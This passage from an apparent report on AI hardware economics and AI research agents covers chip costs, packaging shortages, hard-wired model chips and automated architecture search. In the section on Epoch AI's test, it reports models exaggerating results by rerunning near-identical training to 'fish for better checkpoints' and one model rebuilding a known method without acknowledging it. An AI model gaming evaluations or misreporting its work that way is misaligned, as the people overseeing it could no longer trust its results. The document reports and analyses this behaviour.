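Making design 10 times cheaper makes the whole project only about three times cheaper. Even if design were free, there would still be $50 million to recover, which would take 5,000 chips. At $63,000 each, 6,500 chips would cost customers about $410 million. That is a small order for a company like OpenAI, but far more than anyone would spend on an unproven method. Researchers can make small test chips much more cheaply by sharing a silicon wafer with other projects, though a test chip may be too small to show how well the method would work at full scale.

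This calculation assumes that the competition stands still. Economists have built a more realistic model, in which the buyer can get one specialised chip or spend the same money on a series of ever faster CPUs. The specialised chip is the better choice if

speed advantage ≥ (eʳᵀ − 1) / (rT)

Here T is the number of years of CPU upgrades that the money would buy, and r is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the CPUs' yearly improvement. The right-hand side is the average speed of the CPUs over those years, relative to the first CPU's speed.

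Take a fixed cost of $30 million, a manufacturing cost of $50 per chip, and CPUs that cost $100 and last four years. If the developer sells 83,000 specialised chips, each must cover about $360 of the fixed cost, so it costs about $410. The same money buys 16.5 years of CPUs. When CPUs improve by 48% a year, they average 100 times their original speed over that period, so the specialised chip must be 100 times as fast just to break even. The model gives these sales figures for breaking even:

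| Speed advantage over a CPU | CPUs improving 48% a year | CPUs improving 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

The two rates are US government estimates of how fast CPUs' value for money improved in 2000–2004 and in 2008–2013. The slowdown explains why specialised chips became much more attractive. The number of chips needed is also proportional to the fixed cost, so cutting that cost from $200 million to $65 million would again reduce the number by about two-thirds.

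Google's first TPU shows how a single large buyer can provide enough demand to justify a new chip. In 2013 Google estimated that it would need twice as many data centres if its users spoke to voice search for three minutes a day, and a chip for neural networks was cheaper than building them. Thousands of small users with the same total demand would have had trouble organising such a project, unless a cloud company had paid for the chip and rented it out to them.

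Today a new paradigm's main competitor is the matrix unit, which has improved even faster than CPUs did at their best. From the H100 to Rubin, the speed of 8-bit matrix multiplication rose about ninefold in four years, or 73% a year. Suppose a team plans a chip that would run its method 10 times as fast as today's GPUs run a transformer. If the chip takes three years, it will be only 1.9 times as fast as the GPUs available by then. If AI shortens the project to 14 months, it will be about five times as fast. These figures somewhat overstate the threat, because newer GPUs also contain more silicon and cost more, but the time AI saves may still be worth more to a newcomer than the money it saves.

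### Packaging, memory and racks

A company with a finished design still has to compete for factory space and parts. Few factories can package AI accelerators, which means mounting the processor and stacks of fast memory side by side on a piece of silicon that connects them. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency listed shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, along with slow grid connections, among the limits on the growth of data centres. The market research company IDC said in December that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available memory capacity. Big customers reserve supplies long in advance, so a newcomer would probably have to wait even if AI finished its design overnight.

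Established companies are short of parts too. AMD had planned to give each MI455X up to a terabyte of slower memory alongside its fast memory. Shan and colleagues say it dropped the plan because supply was tight.

AMD's new Helios racks also show how much can go wrong after the chip is finished. In July 2026 AMD said that Helios was in full production, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). Two days later, Shan and colleagues reported that production was increasing slowly. Each of a rack's six switch trays contains 1,728 cables, and any of them can fail during assembly. Signals between the GPUs and the switches also fade so much that a rack needs more than 550 extra chips to restore them, and technicians have to tune each one. Nvidia had trouble with similar cabling in an earlier rack and removed it from the next, but by then it was too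 late for AMD to change Helios.

The trouble only delayed AMD. 杨 (2026), in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*, reports that by early November the first racks were running at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and AMD expected many more by the end of the year. A startup might not have survived the same delay. Better AI could have predicted some of these faults, but Nvidia learned much of what it knew about cables by building racks.

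A newcomer can avoid some of the shortages by using an older manufacturing process. Sankaralingam notes that several factories have spare capacity at 12 or 7 nanometres, and that moving from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up transformers by at most 2.9 times. If a method gained a tenfold advantage from its own circuits, that would more than make up for the slower process. However, the method would have to use little of the scarcest memory, which favours small models and methods that keep their data on the chip.

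### Chips that customers already own

Companies have also spent heavily on GPUs and TPUs. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend a total of about $500 billion that year, much of it on AI data centres. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Even AMD, a distant second to Nvidia in AI chips, had data-centre sales of $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier.

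This spending protects the current paradigm because the money has already been spent. If a GPU with its share of the rack cost $73,000 and uses 3 kilowatts, including cooling, it needs about $2,000 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Keeping the GPU costs its owner little more than that electricity, while replacing it means paying the full price of a new chip, so the new chip could be half the price of a new GPU and still not be worth buying.

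Installed GPUs are a weaker barrier to switching when demand for computing is growing this fast. Most of the chips that will be running in five years have not been made yet, and a customer equipping a new data centre has to buy new chips whichever design they choose. Where electricity is the limit, scrapping working GPUs can also be profitable. A chip that did five times as much work per watt would let the owner of a full data centre sell five times as much computing without waiting for a bigger grid connection.

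### Chips for one architecture or one model

If AI makes chip design cheap, the incumbent paradigm can have more specialised chips too. In 2024 the startup Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. Etched expected to fit far more arithmetic circuits on the chip by leaving out those that make a GPU flexible. Before the chip was finished, the company predicted that a server with eight Sohu chips would generate more than 500,000 tokens per second with a Llama model of 70 billion weights, matching 160 H100s. Etched described Sohu as a bet on transformers, since the chip would be useless if another architecture replaced them.

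Taalas, a startup in Toronto, goes further and builds a single model into the chip. Its first product, from February 2026, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The weights are part of the circuits, so the chip does not fetch them from separate memory and needs none of the fast memory that is in short supply. Taalas says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, nearly 10 times as many as the fastest competing hardware. To save space, the company rounded the weights to 3 or 6 bits, which made the model's answers somewhat worse.

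Taalas changes only two layers of a chip's wiring for each new model, and expects to turn a model into hardware in two months. It says that 24 people developed its first product for $30 million, with little need for the most advanced manufacturing. A small team with an unusual method could therefore afford to develop its own chip.

Verified programs might suit this approach better than neural networks. A program with a proof should rarely need to change, and fixed circuits can evaluate many rules at once, as FPGAs already do with decision trees. The circuits would need a separate proof that they match the program, but chip companies routinely do this kind of checking.

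Transformers will probably benefit first, though, because they already have customers. All the AI accelerators described here, from Redwood to Jalapeño, run the current kind of model. If hard-wired models catch on, a new method will have to compete with a transformer built into a custom chip rather than one running on a GPU. By Taalas's figures, a method that matched the speed of the fastest ordinary hardware would run about a tenth as fast as a hard-wired transformer. But larger models may not fit on such chips, and companies that replace their models every few months may not want to wait two months for each new version.

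## AI systems that search for new methods

AI can write kernels and do much of the work of designing a chip, but a new paradigm also needs a new method. Researchers now use AI agents to search for these methods. In theory, an agent could revive ideas that people neglected because they ran badly on GPUs. But agents also test their ideas on GPUs, and the tests often favor ideas that run fast on them.

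### ASI-Arch

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented ASI-Arch, a system that designs parts of language models with almost no human involvement. It searched for better forms of linear attention, in which a layer keeps a memory of fixed size, and started from DeltaNet. It repeated the following loop:

1. An AI model called the Researcher takes one of the ten best designs so far and changes its code. It also sees four other good designs, lessons from past experiments, and notes on relevant papers.
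2. Automatic checks reject ideas that are too similar to earlier ones and code that lets the model look ahead in the text.
3. A second model, the Engineer, trains a small network with 20 million weights on 1 billion tokens and repairs the code if it crashes.
4. The design gets a score with three equal parts: the improvement in training error, the improvement on language tests, and another AI model's opinion of the design's novelty, simplicity and efficiency.
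5. A third model, the Analyzer, compares the result with those of related designs and records the lessons.

The AI system ASI-Arch tested 1,773 model designs, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet, an existing design. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 designs in models with 340 million weights, where 105 beat the existing designs, and then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or about $50,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

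| Model (1.3 billion weights) | Average on 14 tests | Tokens per second in training | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.0% | 5,063 | 11.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.5% | 4,959 | 11.5 |
| Mamba-2 | 51.4% | 4,476 | 11.3 |
| Five ASI-Arch designs | 51.1% to 52.0% | 3,426 to 4,168 | 16.3 to 22.8 |

The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba-2's lead of 0.34. These results are much more modest than the paper's original title implies. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the paper under that title, "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", which refers to the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 with moves that surprised experts. One of the five finalists did worse than Mamba-2, and a single test can move the average by half the winning margin. Gated DeltaNet, which usually beats DeltaNet,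 finished below it mainly because it scored 6.6 points lower on one set of yes-or-no questions.

The comparison also gave every model the same amount of text rather than the same GPU time. In the time the new designs took to train, DeltaNet could have been trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have erased their lead. On the seven tests common to both model sizes, the best design's lead over DeltaNet also shrank from 2.9 points at 340 million weights to 1.4 points at 1.3 billion, although the larger models had 15 times as much training text.

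The search seems repeatable. Xu and colleagues ran a shorter version twice with a different AI model, and the best scores differed by only 3.4%.

### Designs that ASI-Arch could not favour

A monitor in ASI-Arch stopped any training run that was more than twice as slow as the baseline, however well the network was learning. The Researcher's instructions also required its designs to process text in chunks, avoid ordinary attention, and remain compatible with `torch.compile`. Each design had to fit into a fixed network trained by gradient descent.

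A spiking network that saves work when its neurons are silent would therefore have had almost no chance. The same is true of a recurrent network that applies a nonlinear function at every step. A decision tree could not have entered the search. Even DeltaNet would probably have failed the speed test before 2024, when researchers found a block algorithm for it.

ASI-Arch's designs also reflected human researchers' preferences. Its notes came from about 100 papers on linear attention and related designs, which researchers had already spent years adapting to GPUs. An AI model that traced the ideas in the 105 best designs attributed 48.6% to these papers, 44.8% to the system's own experiments and only 6.6% to original ideas. The best designs mostly combined familiar parts, such as convolutions and gates that control how much information passes through.

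Newer projects search similar areas. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also looks for better training data and training algorithms, but its architecture search again covers linear attention. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), 16 agents based on GPT-6 Astra share 80 rounds of research. They can change how a layer stores, updates and reads its memory, but not the network's depth, width or feed-forward layers.

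These limits make sense when the goal is a better model for existing GPUs, and they keep experiments cheap. But such projects provide little evidence about whether AI could find a new paradigm, because they did not allow it to search for one.

### How a search inherits the hardware lottery

The speed limit is the most obvious source of bias, but giving every candidate the same training time can also favor methods that run fast on existing hardware. Suppose a search gives each candidate 10 GPU-hours. One is a transformer, and the other needs one-fifth as many operations per token but runs them 50 times more slowly. The second candidate gets through only a tenth as much text in that time, so it can score badly even if the idea behind it is good.

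The bias accumulates as the search builds on its earlier results. ASI-Arch chose the starting point for each new design from the ten best so far, so a design with a poor first score had no successors. Some researchers kept working on neural networks for decades before suitable hardware arrived, whereas a search of this kind can abandon an idea after a single experiment.

Many other AI research projects use speed on a GPU as the main score. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that entrants in one public contest have cut the time to train a copy of GPT-2 from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. It also describes an agent, run by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, that tried about 700 changes to a similar program in two days and found about 20 that together cut training time by 11%. In such tests, a faster kernel counts as much as a better way of learning. Agents could therefore strengthen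 the hardware lottery, because they can cheaply make thousands of small changes that fit neural networks even more closely to GPUs.

Small experiments can also miss methods that help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026) discusses such methods in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In a hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. ASI-Arch's first round used only about 10¹⁷ operations per design, and training a leading model can take hundreds of millions of times as many, so ASI-Arch could easily have discarded a method that only becomes useful at that scale.

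### Scoring without GPU time

One alternative is to count training steps. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents reduce the number of steps that a small GPT model needs to reach a set level of error. The agents started from 3,290 steps, while the latest claimed record in the public contest was 2,600. The winning changes improved the rule for updating the weights, since a faster kernel does not reduce the number of steps. But agents can easily exploit this score by doing far more work in each step.

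Counting operations avoids this problem but ignores the cost of moving data. Capsule networks would have done well by this measure, since they needed a quarter as many operations as a convolutional network. A search might then select methods that use each number only once, which would be slow on almost any chip. A fairer score would estimate energy:

energy = operations × energy per operation + bytes moved × energy per byte

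Horowitz's 2014 figures imply about 4 picojoules per multiplication and roughly 200 per byte fetched from separate memory. At those rates, an incumbent method that needs 1,000 trillion multiplications and fetches one byte for every 100 of them would use about 6,000 joules. A rival that needs 200 trillion multiplications but fetches one byte for each would use about 41,000 joules, almost seven times as much energy for a fifth as many multiplications.

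This formula leaves out the energy used to issue instructions and the possibility of keeping the data on the chip. A simulator can include both, and agents like Sankaralingam's could adapt the simulator to each method. The results would still be uncertain, as they are even for existing chips. Intel's Loihi 2 used seven times as much energy per token with 24 chips as researchers had estimated from one.

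The model would also still need to be trained, and a detailed chip simulator is far too slow for that. The search would therefore have to measure quality on real GPUs and use the simulator only to estimate speed. ASI-Arch's first round took about 10,000 GPU-hours. With methods that run 50 times more slowly, it would take 500,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.25 million instead of $25,000. A large AI company could easily afford this, but most university groups could not.

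The search could take less work if it compared small models after equal amounts of training text and had agents write fast kernels only for the best few. An agent could also try to rewrite a slow method as matrix multiplication, as people did for DeltaNet. AI is well suited to this kind of rewriting because a computer can check whether the new version gives the same results and measure how fast it runs.

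AI systems that search for new methods can avoid much of the hardware lottery if their developers score candidate methods in a way that doesn't favor existing hardware. But developers have little commercial reason to do this, because a company that spends more on a hardware-neutral search may end up with a method that runs badly on every chip it owns.

### Inventing a method without a narrow target

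Even with a fair score, the AI has to come up with a good idea and test it properly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for improving an already trained language model. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper, and neither could use the internet.

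GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by adapting older methods, while Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Sol's figure would have been 35% under a more generous assessment, but its method made training much slower, and Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time. That comparison is reasonable for two methods meant for GPUs, but it would also penalize a new method that was slow only because it lacked good kernels.

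Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company using such agents to look for a new paradigm would have to check every promising result itself.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch gave it the paper. The models evidently had trouble both inventing the idea and implementing it, even though SDPO works with ordinary language models on ordinary GPUs.

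In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the broader task of answering the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPU time. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have influenced them, but the AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance either.

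How the agents failed matters more here than their grades. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, often after tests on tiny datasets, and never fundamentally changed direction again. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. A new paradigm will usually look bad at first because its software is poor and nobody has tuned it. Researchers who give up this quickly are therefore unlikely to find one.

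These two studies cover only three research questions, and AI is improving fast. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, so AI can clearly have original ideas. But a new kind of AI is harder to test than a proof, which a computer can check, because the only reliable test is to build it at a useful size. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic described Claude as able to do the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. For now, AI research agents mainly speed up work on the current paradigm.

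### How long a newcomer would take to catch up

If AI did find a promising method, better algorithms might eventually make up for unsuitable hardware. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold.

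The catch-up time depends on how much faster the newcomer improves than the incumbent:

years to catch up = log(hardware penalty) / log(newcomer's yearly gain / incumbent's yearly gain)

The table assumes that both methods initially need the same number of operations and that the new method becomes six times as efficient every year. The penalties of 31 and 135 are for using Rubin's general arithmetic units instead of its matrix units at 16 and 8 bits, respectively.

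| Hardware penalty | Incumbent stands still | Incumbent improves threefold a year | Incumbent improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 years | 3.3 years | Never |
| 31 | 1.9 years | 5.0 years | Never |
| 135 | 2.7 years | 7.1 years | Never |

The incumbent will keep improving, so a tenfold penalty is a bigger obstacle than the 1.3 years in the first row suggests. The sixfold rate is also for neural networks, which have thousands of researchers and enormous budgets. A new method would have neither, although it may have more easy improvements left. It could also copy some of the incumbent's progress, such as better training data, which would slow the growth of the gap.

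### A faster-moving target

The incumbent paradigm may now be improving faster than these estimates suggest. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, analysed 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The models' log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

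This may not last. The pseudonymous writer gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. Solving the problem could have released two years of delayed progress at once. If so, the recent rate is weak evidence about the rate in 2027. Prediction error also doesn't measure progress from later stages of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

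A similar dispute concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders cannot check this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests instead that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, whose model progress sped up by a similar amount in 2024.

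If AI systems that do research double the pace of progress, a sixfold yearly gain becomes 36-fold. A newcomer with the same help could make up a tenfold penalty in about eight months if the incumbent did not improve. But if only the incumbent had that help, its lead would grow sixfold every year. The newcomer therefore needs its own AI systems to do research and, above all, the computing power for their experiments.

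Other evidence makes entry look cheaper. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains in ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 2,000 Rubin GPUs could do 10²⁶ operations in about 12 weeks. If each GPU rented for $5 an hour, the run would cost about $20 million, so a well-funded startup could pay for a full-scale test of a new method that suits GPUs.

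A method that had to use the general arithmetic units would need 135 times as many GPUs for the same number of operations, or 270,000, and would cost about $2.7 billion. If it needed only a tenth as many operations, it would still cost $270 million. The final training run is also only part of the expense. Kaplan still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers have to run many experiments before they know what to train.
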